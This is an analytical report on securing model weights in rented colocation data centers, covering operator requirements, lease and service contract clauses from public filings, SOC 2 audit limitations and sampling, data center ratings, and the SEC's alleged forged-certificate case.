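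The inspection requirement in *Colo Requirements* doesn't state what an inspector may look at. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements*, a companion list for suppliers who bring their own machines, mentions neat cabling, clean space, and the separation of hot and cold air. SF Compute checks the machines much more thoroughly. It requires up to 24 hours of tests on each server and then, normally, one to five days of tests on the whole cluster, because it "does not rely on a vendor's attestations alone". A developer could likewise test a facility's doors and guards instead of relying only on the vendor's word.

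### Scoring an invented site

Site C is a hypothetical colocation building in a city. An operator rents it from a landlord and runs the power and cooling. The operator has all three required certificates, but the site has no fence. Five tenants share one hall, where each has locked racks but no cage. The guards work for a firm that the landlord hired, and the operator has no contract with that firm.

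| Requirement | Tier | Site C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge readers, mantrap, visitor logs | Core | All present | Pass |
| Measures against unauthorized access to hall and hardware | Core | Locked hall, locked racks | Pass |
| Inspection on request | Core | Operator offers a video tour | Pass |
| Staff around the clock | Core | Operator's staff, working remotely at night | Pass |
| Smoke detection, backup power, cooling | Core | All present | Pass |
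| SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, PCI-DSS | Core | All current | Pass |
| Perimeter fence | Nice-to-have | None | Miss |
| Single-tenant cage | Nice-to-have | None | Miss |
| Who employs the guards | Not on the list | Landlord's firm | Not scored |

Site C meets every Core requirement, so SF Compute could accept it, perhaps with a promise to build a cage.

Suppose a developer requires that only people it has approved can reach the machines that hold its weights, that anyone else has an escort, and that it can see a record of every entry. Site C fails all three requirements. Technicians from the other four tenants have valid badges for the hall and can walk up to the racks alone, although the developer has approved none of them. The landlord's firm chooses the guards. The operator owns the visitor log, which might omit people with permanent badges.

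The two results are compatible because SF Compute requires the site to stop "unauthorized" people, and at Site C the operator and the landlord decide who is authorized.

The timely-detection rule shows how much this matters. Suppose another tenant's technician wants to steal a disk. The technician can open the hall with a badge and force the rack's lock in a minute, all without setting off an alarm. The first warning comes when the server reports a missing disk. The thief then needs 2 minutes to leave the building and a guard needs 3 minutes to respond, so the guard arrives a minute too late even if the remote staff realize at once that the disk was stolen and not broken.

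A cage with an alarm on its door would give an earlier first warning. The thief would still need a minute to get through the cage, a minute for the rack and 2 minutes to leave, so the guard would arrive a minute before the thief got out. The fence would make no difference to a thief who works in the building, so this developer needs the cage far more than the fence, although SF Compute puts both in the same tier.

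### Inspections and records

A developer that wants to use a building like Site C has to add its own terms. US securities filings give some evidence of the terms large customers obtain, because listed companies must publish important contracts. The companies may black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that they treat as confidential, and they redact many security terms on this basis. Some landlords also withhold the tenant's name. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the data center company Hut 8 declined to name the tenant for a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion.

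Two filings show CoreWeave as both a tenant and a supplier in a hosting chain. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains CoreWeave's lease for a building with six data halls of 25 megawatts each. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, signed in December 2023, covers the computing power that CoreWeave rents to Meta.

If the contract allows inspections "on request", it also needs to specify the notice period, how often inspections can happen and who may attend. A developer might ask for two planned visits a year, plus others at an hour's notice, with the right to bring an outside expert, set off an alarm and time the guards' response. The developer would also limit virtual inspections to minor follow-ups, because the person holding the camera chooses what to show.

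The Applied Digital lease has a section whose heading includes the word "audits", but no clause in the published text gives CoreWeave a right to audit the building. That right may appear in Schedule N, an attachment of access control requirements that Applied Digital left out of the filing.

The clause on the landlord's own entry refers to Schedule N, and the rest is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Applied Digital's staff need permission or an escort to enter the halls. The staff probably have regular reasons to go in or work nearby, because the landlord maintains the liquid cooling, power equipment and fire suppression that serve the halls.

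The lease requires Applied Digital to provide on-site security around the clock, key cards for the building and the halls, and video surveillance. Applied Digital also reserves the right to film everyone who enters or leaves. The published text doesn't entitle CoreWeave to copies of the recordings or the key card data.

A developer would ask to receive badge records as the system creates them, and video on request for at least 90 days after recording. It could then compare the records with repair orders and ask, for example, why someone spent 20 minutes in the hall at 2 a.m. when no machine had failed. Live records are also harder to falsify later, because the operator can't change the developer's copy. But an operator that controls the badge system can still falsify an entry before sending it.

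Applied Digital must also obtain certain security certificates, whose names it redacted, within six months after CoreWeave's lease of the first hall begins, so CoreWeave may have customers' models in the building for six months before a certificate exists. SF Compute's written rule is stricter, but its diligence route allows a similar gap. The lease makes any certificate documents that CoreWeave receives confidential, so a developer further down the contract chain needs a clause that lets CoreWeave share them.

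### Notice of incidents

The contract with Meta requires CoreWeave to report a security incident immediately after discovering it, and no later than a deadline that is redacted in the filing. CoreWeave must describe what happened, which of Meta's resources are affected and how it is responding, and send further details as they become known. It may not tell the press or other third parties about the incident without Meta's approval, unless data protection law requires it to.

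The definition of an incident covers unauthorized access to confidential information, but it covers a breach of physical safeguards only if the breach counts as a security breach under data privacy and security laws. If a stranger spent ten minutes in a data hall without touching any data, as far as anyone knows, the intrusion might not qualify. A developer would want to hear about it at once, because it may take weeks to establish whether the stranger attached something to a machine. The developer could define a physical incident separately, as any unexplained entry, forced lock, missing disk or gap in the camera record.

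The deadline also starts only when CoreWeave discovers the incident. If a landlord's guard finds a door forced open on Monday and the landlord tells CoreWeave on Friday, CoreWeave can report it that evening and still be on time. The developer needs either a deadline for each company in the chain or one that starts when any of them learns of the incident.

### Staff, failed disks and repairs

A vetting clause sets out who needs a background check, who pays for it and how quickly a person loses access after leaving the job. A developer might also ask for a list of the few people who can reach its racks and the right to reject any of them. An operator may refuse, since the same technicians serve all its tenants and employment law limits what it can share, and the usual alternative is to use escorts.

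OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) are standard terms that require companies providing it with professional services to have administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The terms apply to all staff and systems that handle OpenAI's confidential data. They don't cover the hosting of its models, but they show that a developer can write one set of terms and attach it to many contracts.

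Failed disks need their own contract clause. Meta can ask CoreWeave to delete all its data when the contract ends, but software can't erase a disk that no longer responds. Faulty servers may also leave the building, because under *Cluster Requirements* SF Compute keeps no spare server chassis, and a broken one goes back to the manufacturer unless the manufacturer repairs it on site. A developer would require technicians to remove the disks before a server leaves, keep them in a locked container, and shred them in front of a witness who records the serial numbers.

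Under the Applied Digital lease, if CoreWeave leaves equipment behind when the lease ends and doesn't collect it within 30 days of a written notice, the landlord may dispose of the equipment as it likes. That is an ordinary term for furniture, but old disks left behind could end up with a reseller.

Repair deadlines should depend on the risk. A broken lock on the hall might need a guard beside it within the hour and a repair within a day, while a failed camera in a corridor could wait three days. The deadline for a failed spare chiller should likewise reflect that it does no immediate harm but leaves the site without a reserve. The tenant also needs a remedy if the operator keeps missing deadlines. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* recommends negotiating a right to take over the landlord's services, which is useful if maintenance problems persist or a less experienced landlord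 buys the building. The lease with Applied Digital has a clause headed "Self-Help", the usual name for a tenant's right to fix a fault itself, but its content is redacted in the filing.

### Suspending and leaving

A developer that controls the software and the encryption keys can usually withdraw its weights from an unsafe building without anyone's permission, but the contract determines who pays for the idle machines. A suspension clause would let the developer stop using the site, and stop paying for it, until the operator has fixed a serious security fault.

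Meta may limit, suspend or end CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has violated their agreement, or if CoreWeave fails to cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. The clause does not mention fees.

Leaving permanently is harder. The law firm Pillsbury advises customers to negotiate termination rights for uncured breaches and chronic failures, so they aren't stuck in a building that no longer meets their requirements. It also recommends securing the right to remove equipment and keep access while winding down.

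CoreWeave can leave Applied Digital's building for any reason, but only if it pays all the base rent for the rest of the term. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement for Colossus 1 allows an exit on 90 days' notice. If Applied Digital breaks the lease, CoreWeave can give notice to terminate only after allowing it time to fix the problem, with more time if the repair is slow but under way. The notice lapses if Applied Digital fixes the problem before the notice period ends.

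This procedure suits faults the landlord can repair, such as a broken chiller. After a theft, the landlord could cure the breach under the contract by replacing the lock and retraining the guards, even though the thief would still have the model weights. A developer would therefore list events that allow it to end the contract immediately, such as a confirmed theft, a falsified record or a refused inspection.

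### What a payment can repair

Colocation contracts usually compensate customers for failures with service credits, which are discounts on a later bill. Compute Law Blog's *Colocation agreements and SLAs for AI data centers*, an overview by a law student, reports that credits are almost always the customer's only remedy for a missed service level and are typically capped at half the monthly bill. It gives wholesale prices of about $130 to $190 per kilowatt per month in late 2024. At those prices, a 2-megawatt site costs $260,000 to $380,000 a month, so the typical cap would be $130,000 to $190,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model's weights cost to develop.

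A credit is a roughly appropriate remedy for a power cut, because the customer lost some hours of service. But a theft may not stop the machines at all, in which case no service level is missed and no credit is due.

A claim for damages could recover more, but the published contracts also limit damages. Under the Applied Digital lease, neither side can recover lost profits or lost business opportunities, which would make up most of the harm from stolen weights. CoreWeave's contract with Meta has a similar exclusion and a separate limit for security breaches. The amount of that limit is redacted in the filing, along with a sentence that may contain exceptions.

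Customers can get better terms. Under the Meta contract, CoreWeave covers third-party claims over intellectual property or contractual rights. In another customer's contract, CoreWeave also agreed to cover third-party claims over a security incident, unless the customer caused it. The second term would help a developer whose customers sue after a breach, but it wouldn't compensate the developer for a competitor's use of its model.

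Financial penalties can still influence an operator's behavior before a theft. An operator that loses a month's rent for each refused inspection will probably allow inspections. Penalties for breaches the developer can observe, such as late records or an unrepaired lock, are more useful than a large claim after a theft that the developer may never discover or be able to prove.

### Bargaining in a scarce market

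An operator may refuse many of these terms if other tenants are waiting. Compute Law Blog cites a US colocation vacancy rate of 1.6% at the end of 2024, and 0.3% in Northern Virginia. According to a trade report it also cites, providers treat their service terms as fixed because they have built those terms into their systems. The vacancy figures are two years old, and special security terms may be easier to negotiate than standard service levels. Still, a customer that needs only 2 megawatts is unlikely to persuade a large operator to change how it runs its buildings.

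Large tenants get better terms. With some exceptions, CoreWeave's agreement bars Applied Digital from transferring the property, or control of the company that holds it, to a CoreWeave competitor. The restriction covers the competitors that CoreWeave lists in its financial reports and a limited number that it may name separately. These might not include the rivals of an AI developer that rents from CoreWeave, so the developer would have to ask CoreWeave to name them.

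A tenant has the most influence before it signs, since contracts are long and moving is expensive. Morgan Lewis notes that providers often seek commitments of up to a decade, some with automatic renewal. Core Scientific, another data center company, hosts CoreWeave at six sites under 12-year contracts.

### Reaching the landlord and the guards

At Site C, the developer's contract with a cloud provider binds only the provider. A flow-down clause would require the provider to put the same duties into its contract with the operator, who would do the same with the landlord, and the landlord with the guard firm. The developer should also ask for the relevant pages of each signed contract, because otherwise it knows only that the provider promised to pass the duties on.

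The contract with Meta has a flow-down clause, which requires CoreWeave to get Meta's written approval for any subcontractor it uses to provide its services and to ensure that the subcontractor agrees to all the applicable obligations. It is unclear whether a landlord counts as a subcontractor. CoreWeave could argue that Meta is buying computing power and that the building is just something CoreWeave rents in order to supply it, like an office. The security standards attached to the contract might settle the question, but the filing doesn't reproduce them. A developer can avoid the argument by naming landlords, operators and guard firms in the clause.

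Even with a good clause, the developer usually can't enforce it directly. Under Applied Digital's lease, the landlord has obligations only to the tenant, CoreWeave. CoreWeave may let its own customers put machines in the halls, but they can't have more rights against the landlord than CoreWeave has. If a guard fails to do what the lease requires, the customer has to persuade CoreWeave to complain.

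CoreWeave also supplies OpenAI with bare-metal machines under a separate *Master Services Agreement*, which it filed with redactions. CoreWeave (2025) valued its OpenAI contracts at up to about $22.4 billion in total and said the latest would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models. A weak clause in a contract between CoreWeave and a landlord could therefore affect some of the most valuable model weights in the industry.

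The companies in a chain can also change. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) describes how CoreWeave moved its lease of one North Dakota data center, and half of its lease of another, to a subsidiary in March 2026 as part of a refinancing. Applied Digital released CoreWeave from the first lease in exchange for a guarantee that takes effect only after certain events. One of these events is the end of the subsidiary's contract with its own colocation customer, so the chain includes at least one more company after the subsidiary. A flow-down clause should bind whoever takes over a contract, and the developer should hear about the transfer before it happens.

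The longest chain of leases in these filings is at a site in Somerset, New York. According to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), the landowner leases part of the site to Brookings, which leases it to Akela, which leases data center space to the cloud provider Fluidstack. Fluidstack can also host its own customers there. Google backs Fluidstack's lease financially but did not sign it. Google nevertheless negotiated the right to rely directly on Akela's duties under that lease if Google's equipment is lost or damaged in the building. Fluidstack must also pay the replacement cost of any Google equipment that its own staff lose or damage.

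A developer could ask a landlord for the same kind of direct right, covering inspections and incident notices as well as equipment. The clause would have to state that the loss includes the data, since a stolen disk costs only a few hundred dollars to replace.

The Somerset agreement also creates a risk for Fluidstack's customers. If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying rent, Google can take over the lease, and in some circumstances it must. Google then has to offer Fluidstack's customers that use at least 200 megawatts up to 12 months of continued use of the space. During that time, these customers must follow Google's reasonable security policies, and Google's staff may be present whenever the customers enter. If one of these customers were a competing AI developer, Google would control access to that developer's machines. The developer would need the right to remove its disks before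 the takeover.

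## What a SOC 2 report shows about a building

SF Compute requires three certificates from an operator. The SOC 2 Type II report is the most useful of these to a developer because it lists individual controls and the tests an accountant ran on them. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* is more than 50 pages long.

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and independent accounting firms do the audits. Companies usually share their reports only with customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, but a few reports are online in full.

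### How an accountant makes the report

The company under audit first describes its service: the sites, the staff, its promises to customers, and the controls it uses to keep those promises. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls work. The auditor then questions staff, watches them work, inspects records, and gives an opinion.

The yardstick is AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). AICPA revised its explanatory notes in late 2022 but left the criteria themselves unchanged, as the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) points out. Two criteria matter most for a building:

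- CC6.4, on physical access, requires a company to let only authorized people into places such as data centers. The 2020 notes suggest that someone approves each person's access, that the company removes it when the person no longer needs it, and that it reviews the list periodically.
- A1.2, on environmental protection, requires a company to install, maintain and monitor protections against threats such as fire, water, bad weather and failed cooling. The notes also suggest keeping backups far enough away that one event is unlikely to destroy both copies.

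Criterion CC6.5 also requires a company to keep protecting a disk until nobody can recover the data on it. CC7.2 covers monitoring, and its notes mention detecting when someone breaks through a physical barrier.

The auditor doesn't have to check every note. A1.2 applies only if the company includes availability in the audit, so a company that includes only security can get a clean report without anyone testing its generators against A1.2. The AI cloud provider Lambda included both security and availability, according to its *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025).

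CC6.4 also ends with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 audit, these objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements for its system. AICPA's *Trust Services Mapping to ISO 27001* (2018) calls the criteria "outcome-based". This sounds like the second meaning of "equivalent" described earlier (the same result by whatever means), except that the audited company's managers choose the result. Digital Realty, for example, promises "commercially reasonable industry standards" of physical security, which an operator could meet in a building that a foreign intelligence service could easily enter.

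In a Type I SOC 2 report, one of two types, the auditor judges only whether the controls are well designed on a given date. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers the design of METR's controls as of August 1, 2025. At a data center, a Type I auditor could approve the visitor procedure without checking whether the guards follow it.

In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months, and lists each test with its result. A developer needs a Type II report because it is the only one that shows what the auditor checked about physical access to the building. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion on how the controls worked but leaves out the tests and their results.

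### Reading a report for one building

A developer should first check whether the SOC 2 report lists its building. Digital Realty has data centers on six continents, but the report mentioned above covers 18 buildings in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt. The company recommends that customers confirm with their account executive which building they use.

The same part of the report lists the services the auditor examined. Digital Realty included space, physical security, power, fire protection, and heating and cooling, and excluded every other service. The exclusion covers "remote hands" work, such as having the operator's technicians replace a developer's disks. A developer that uses this service would need other evidence about how the technicians work.

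The next thing to check is the period the report covers. Digital Realty's report covers calendar year 2023, and the auditor, Schellman, signed it on March 19, 2024, when the newest evidence was already 11 weeks old. A customer who relied on it until the next report came out a year later would be using some evidence that was more than two years old.

The auditor's opinion comes next, in one of four forms. An "unqualified", or clean, opinion means that the controls worked "in all material respects". A qualified opinion makes an exception for a specific problem. An adverse opinion means that the problems were serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide.

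A report can have a clean opinion even if some controls failed, so the developer also has to read the exceptions, which are the tests that found a problem. The report by Discourse (2026) is a good example. Discourse hosts online forums and doesn't develop AI, but like many AI developers, it keeps some of its own servers in colocation buildings. Its auditor, Schellman, gave it a clean opinion for June 2025 through May 2026.

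Schellman tested two of Discourse's own controls under CC6.4, which require Discourse to keep a list of the people it allows into its data centers and to review that list every quarter. The list existed, but nobody reviewed it in two of the four quarters. If those quarters were consecutive, nine months could have passed between reviews, and someone who had changed jobs could have kept access all that time. Discourse said it had since set up automatic alerts that remind the responsible staff and escalate unfinished reviews before the deadline. Schellman did not test these alerts.

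Schellman notes that an exception is not necessarily a weakness in the system as a whole. A late review may well matter little to a forum host, but a developer with model weights behind the same door would want to see the list.

The developer should also look for controls that customers must run themselves, which auditors call "complementary user entity controls". Digital Realty states that its customers don't need any. But it gives a badge to anyone a customer's authorized approver names, and cancels the badge when the customer asks. If the customer forgets to report that a technician has left, the technician's badge still works, even though Digital Realty has followed its procedure. When a developer rents from a cloud provider, the provider is usually responsible for reporting departures.

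Finally, the developer has to find out how the report treats subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the subcontractor's controls too. Under the carve-out method, the company only lists the kinds of controls it expects the subcontractor to have.

Discourse carves out all its data centers, which belong to Hurricane Electric, Equinix and Amazon. Schellman did not evaluate these companies' controls and assumed in its clean opinion that they worked. The report therefore contains no tests of the locks, guards or cameras at any of the buildings. An operator's own report can have the same gap, since operators also use subcontractors. For example, the US operator Flexential used Equinix to house its equipment in Europe.

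### A cloud provider in rented space

Runpod, one of the smaller AI cloud providers, places machines in other companies' data centers. When it announced its first Type II report, which covered six months, Runpod said that its certifications apply to its own systems and that the data centers behind its "Secure Cloud" service have separate SOC 2 Type II reports. A developer that rents from Runpod therefore needs at least two reports, one from Runpod and one from the data center's operator.

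The second one might not exist for every building. Runpod's published requirements for data center partners are looser than the announcement suggests. A partner's parent organization needs only a SOC 2 Type I report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or compliance with the payment card standard PCI DSS. Every current partner may exceed this minimum, but a developer can't assume so. On its compliance page, Runpod tells customers that coverage can vary by region and provider, and that they should confirm what they need.

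A developer can learn more about the building from Runpod's other requirements. Partners must have security and technical staff on site around the clock. They must keep Runpod's servers in a secure rack or cage, in an area that only the partner's people and approved data center staff can enter, and log access to that area. Runpod also reviews evidence such as access logs and power test results. A developer could ask to see the same evidence for the building it uses.

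Larger providers' public statements leave similar questions open. CoreWeave requires its colocation providers to follow the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 frameworks throughout their contracts, but a company can follow a framework without having a current report on a particular building. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of AI cloud providers, mentions that Lambda had a team working on SOC 2 Type II requirements for individual sites, which suggests Lambda's company-wide report didn't fully cover each site.

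The dates also have to match. Suppose a cloud provider moved a developer's weights into Site C, the invented building from the previous section, on March 1, 2026. In December the developer collects the paperwork:

| Company | Evidence | What it covers at Site C | Months tested since the weights arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | SOC 2 Type II report, January to June 2026 | The provider's software and its list of badge holders | March to June |
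| Operator | SOC 2 Type II report, calendar year 2025 | Hall doors, visitor log, power and cooling | None |
| Operator | Bridge letter, January to September 2026 | A statement that nothing important has changed | None |
| Landlord's guard firm | Nothing | Nothing | None |

A bridge letter covers the time since the last report. The company's managers write it, and the auditor does not check it. Runpod's *Trust Center*, where customers request its security documents, lists one for 2026.

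Both audit reports for Site C could be clean even though no auditor tested its doors in any month when the weights were there. The operator's report on 2026 will probably arrive around March 2027, a year after the weights arrived. Until then, the developer would have to rely on badge records and its own visit. It would have to ask the landlord about the guards, because nobody has audited them.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

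Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose a data center logs several thousand visits a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random to check whether a guard verified each visitor's identity. If 5% of all the records are faulty, the auditor has about a 28% chance (0.95^25) of finding nothing wrong.

| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 25 shows no fault | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault |
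|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |

Put the other way round, 25 clean records are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault rate above about 11%.

These figures assume that the auditor draws records randomly and independently from a log much larger than the sample. Real audits may not work that way. Discourse's auditor says it sometimes uses its own judgment to select a sample it expects to be representative, and it doesn't give the sample sizes. When there are only a few items, such as four quarterly reviews, an auditor can check them all, and these figures don't apply.

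Faults may also cluster. Suppose a fifth of visits happen at night, and all the faulty records come from the night shift. If 5% of all records are faulty, 25% of the night records are. A sample of 25 daytime records would contain no faulty ones, while a random sample of 25 night records would contain at least one more than 99.9% of the time. A developer that can request only a few records should therefore request those from nights and weekends.

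An auditor who samples only log entries can't find a visitor who never signed in, however large the sample. To find one, the auditor has to start from another source, such as repair orders or camera footage, and check whether each visit was logged. Schellman lists this kind of tracing among its general methods, but a developer has to read the individual tests to see whether the auditor used it for visitors.

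Sampling is also much better at finding repeated lapses than at finding a single attack. If a thief forged one entry in a log of 10,000, a random sample of 25 entries would have a 1 in 400 chance of including it.

### Certificates and data center ratings

Operators often advertise other certificates alongside SOC 2 reports, and the assessors behind them examine quite different things.

Runpod received an ISO 27001 certificate in August 2026 that is valid for three years. Runpod states that the certificate covers the company's system for managing information security, "not individual products or services". The certificate contains no test results. A developer needs the statement of applicability to see which physical controls the company included, and the certificate's scope to see whether it covers the building.

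TIA-942 comes from the Telecommunications Industry Association, a US trade group. According to TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, the current edition includes requirements for power, cooling, fire protection, physical security and monitoring. Buildings can get a rating from 1 to 4. EN 50600, a series of European standards, covers similar topics but has separate scales for availability and physical protection, so a developer can see when a building scores well on power but poorly on keeping people out.

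The Uptime Institute, a US company, rates data centers only on the continuity of their power and cooling. In a Tier III building, staff can take any part of these systems out of service for maintenance without shutting down the machines. A Tier IV building can also keep running after any single piece of equipment fails. Neither rating measures protection from intruders, so a building with poor physical security could still be rated Tier IV.

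| Document | What the assessor examines | Protection from intruders |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's stated controls worked over a period | Yes, unless the report carves out the building |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security risks | Only as far as the company includes physical controls |
| TIA-942 | The building's design and equipment | Yes, as one part of the rating |
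| EN 50600 | The building's design, equipment and operation | Yes, on a separate scale |
| Uptime Tier | Whether power and cooling can continue through maintenance and faults | No |

Operators sometimes use Tier language loosely. Runpod asks its partners to follow "Tier III+" standards, but none of the Uptime Institute's four Tiers is called "III+", and Runpod's wording doesn't require a certificate. If a data center has a certificate, the developer should check whether it covers the finished building or only the design documents, since builders can depart from the plans.

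### How far to rely on the reports

The main argument for audit reports is that one audit can serve thousands of customers. If a building has 200 tenants and each sends inspectors twice a year, it gets 400 inspections a year, more than one a day. Each inspection brings strangers near other tenants' machines and takes up staff who could be watching the doors. An attacker could also pose as an inspector.

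An auditor can see things that a visitor can't, such as a year of access requests from all the tenants. A customer that spends one afternoon at the site sees how the guards behave when they expect a visit. Auditors also have a professional duty to be independent, unlike the customer's own staff or the operator's sales team.

The audited company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit, and decides which sites, services and categories to include. This gives it a reason to leave out a weak building and hire a lenient auditor. Some certificates are forged, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission found at a data center it rented. European rules limit how far banks can rely on certificates and audit reports.

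The criteria also set no minimum strength for security controls, which gives operators a reason to promise less. Suppose one operator promises to admit only people with badges, and another also promises that a guard will reach any alarm within three minutes. Both could get a clean opinion, and nothing in the opinion would show which building is safer. But the auditor would also test the second operator's response time, which gives that operator one more way to fail.

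A developer that negotiates stronger terms can't assume that the auditor tested them. Digital Realty notes that its report describes commitments common to most customers and may not cover commitments made to a particular customer. According to the AICPA, accountants generally don't use the SOC 2 criteria to report on whether a company has complied with a contract.

Another kind of engagement AICPA describes, called "agreed-upon procedures", could fill this gap. The parties decide which checks the accountant will perform, and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion. A developer could ask the accountant to time the guards' responses to ten unannounced alarm tests, or to compare 60 repair orders with the door log and camera footage. The developer would need the operator's consent and would probably have to pay for the work, but it would get numbers it could use directly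 in the timely-detection calculation.

The criteria also predate most of today's large AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most commonly used security standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, "were not designed to secure the AI training context". The Foundation regards many of their controls as essential, but argues that the standards were written for ordinary data centers, which have different equipment and face less determined attackers.

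Several of the gaps it describes concern the building or the people who can enter it. A thief could take a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model, and the Foundation says existing standards don't do enough to protect the systems that store checkpoints. Except at classified sites, standards also rarely require enough protection against attackers who pick up electromagnetic emissions from the machines. Capable states could also attack the systems that control power and cooling, according to the study.

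The Foundation limited its analysis to data centers with one owner and one tenant, used for training the most advanced models, and acknowledged that other ownership arrangements would complicate the problem. A rented building with several tenants is a harder case because the developer may not know who the other tenants are.

As an interim measure, the Foundation recommends starting with the strictest standard set of NIST SP 800-53 controls and adding requirements for AI. NIST has since begun its own analysis with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft released for comment in July that examines threats to purpose-built AI infrastructure and gaps in its security. A developer with enough bargaining power can already ask an operator to add specific controls, such as requiring a second person at every repair, to the description it gives its auditor. The next Type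 II report would then show whether the operator's staff followed them.

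## A forged certificate: the data center rented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission

Reading an audit report or certificate carefully only helps if the document is real. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, rented a data center from 2012 through 2018 after receiving letters that certified the building at the highest level. According to prosecutors, the head of the company that ran the building had invented the body that issued the letters. Much like an AI developer in a rented building, the SEC had a requirement for a site it didn't run, and it accepted a document as proof that the site met it.

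### What prosecutors alleged

On October 15, 2024, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted Deepak Jain, the chief executive of an IT company (IT Brew, 2024). The Department of Justice summarized the charges the next day in a press release, *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*. The indictment calls the company "Company A", and Bisnow, a property news site, identified it as AiNET. The SEC paid the company about $10.7 million to use a data center in Beltsville, Maryland.

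According to the indictment, the building did not meet the SEC's contract requirements. To win the contract, Jain allegedly created an entity called Uptime Council, which purported to inspect and audit data centers, and drafted letters in its name certifying the building as Tier IV. He faced six counts of major fraud, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, and one count of making false statements, with a maximum of five.

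The SEC had problems with security, cooling and power at the building during the contract, and the Department of Justice points out that the standard cited in the letters covers all three. The department doesn't describe the problems, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, a stranger walked in or a door alarm was faulty. The department also doesn't allege that anyone stole data.

The press release also notes that an indictment is only an allegation and that defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty.

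### How the case ended

The criminal case against Jain ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which reached the court on January 21, 2026. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges and normally drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. The SEC's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), had investigated Jain and described the agreement in *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026). Jain must repay the SEC $1 million, pay a $500,000 penalty and do 150 hours of community service.

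SEC OIG says its investigation found that Jain created the entity and drafted the letters. It adds that five years later he had an employee send the SEC an updated letter from the same entity, with further misrepresentations. SEC OIG does not mention a conviction or an admission of guilt.

A civil settlement followed on August 24, 2026. Peoples Gazette's *AiNET, CEO settle with U.S. SEC over submitting claims* (2026) reports that AiNET and Jain, by then its former chief executive, agreed to pay $1.8 million. The payment resolved allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly billing the US government for something it did not get. The government alleged that Uptime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the building. It also alleged that the building fell short of Tier III, which it said was the contract's minimum. Bisnow had reported in 2024 that the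 contract required Tier IV. If the minimum was Tier III, the rating in the letters was one level higher than the SEC had required.

Peoples Gazette does not say whether the $1.8 million includes any of the $1.5 million from the criminal case. Even if the two sums are separate, they come to $3.3 million, less than a third of what the SEC paid for the building.

### Why the letters worked

Neither the Department of Justice nor SEC OIG describes what the SEC's staff did to check the letters. But if the allegations are true, the weak point is fairly clear, because the proof came from the company that the SEC needed to check:

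1. The contract set a technical standard, TIA-942, that few customers can assess for themselves, so the SEC relied on an assessor's letter.
2. The operator supplied the letter. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the SEC dealt with the assessor separately.
3. The assessor's name sounded like that of the Uptime Institute, which issues real Tier certificates, and TIA also called the levels in its standard Tiers at the time. Even the trade publication DatacenterDynamics described the claimed Tier IV certification as the Uptime Institute's.
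4. When problems with security, cooling and power arose, the SEC had a reason to doubt the rating. It still went on paying until 2018.
5. The updated letter came from the same source as the first, so it added no new evidence.

The SEC would have had to ignore the contact details on the letter and start with the organizations behind the ratings, because someone who invents an assessor can also supply a fake phone contact for it. The Uptime Institute could have told the SEC that Uptime Council was a different body. AiNET might have replied that the Institute's opinion was irrelevant because the letters cited TIA's standard. The SEC could then have asked which other buildings Uptime Council had certified and called one of those customers, since a body that had never operated would have had none.

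Checking a public register is even quicker. The Uptime Institute lists certified sites on its website, and TIA's certification program has its own list. A customer should match the address and certification level as well as the company's name, because an operator with one certified building may have others that aren't certified. Some owners may prefer not to be listed, so a missing entry doesn't prove forgery, but the operator should then be able to have the issuer confirm the certificate directly.

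Checking a license would not have helped the SEC much, because US states license the accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports but not the companies that rate data centers. SOC 2 Auditors, a website about choosing an accounting firm for these reports, recommends checking that the firm has an active license from a state accountancy board and is enrolled in peer review, in which other accountants examine its work. Membership of the AICPA is weaker evidence, because it is voluntary and a member can still fail its peer review.

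The SEC could also have tested the building. A Tier III building has to keep running during maintenance, so a customer can ask to watch staff take a power or cooling unit out of service. An operator with other tenants may reasonably refuse to switch off a power line just for a visitor, but the customer can attend the operator's next maintenance instead. If the operator can only service a unit by shutting down the machines that depend on it, the building isn't Tier III.

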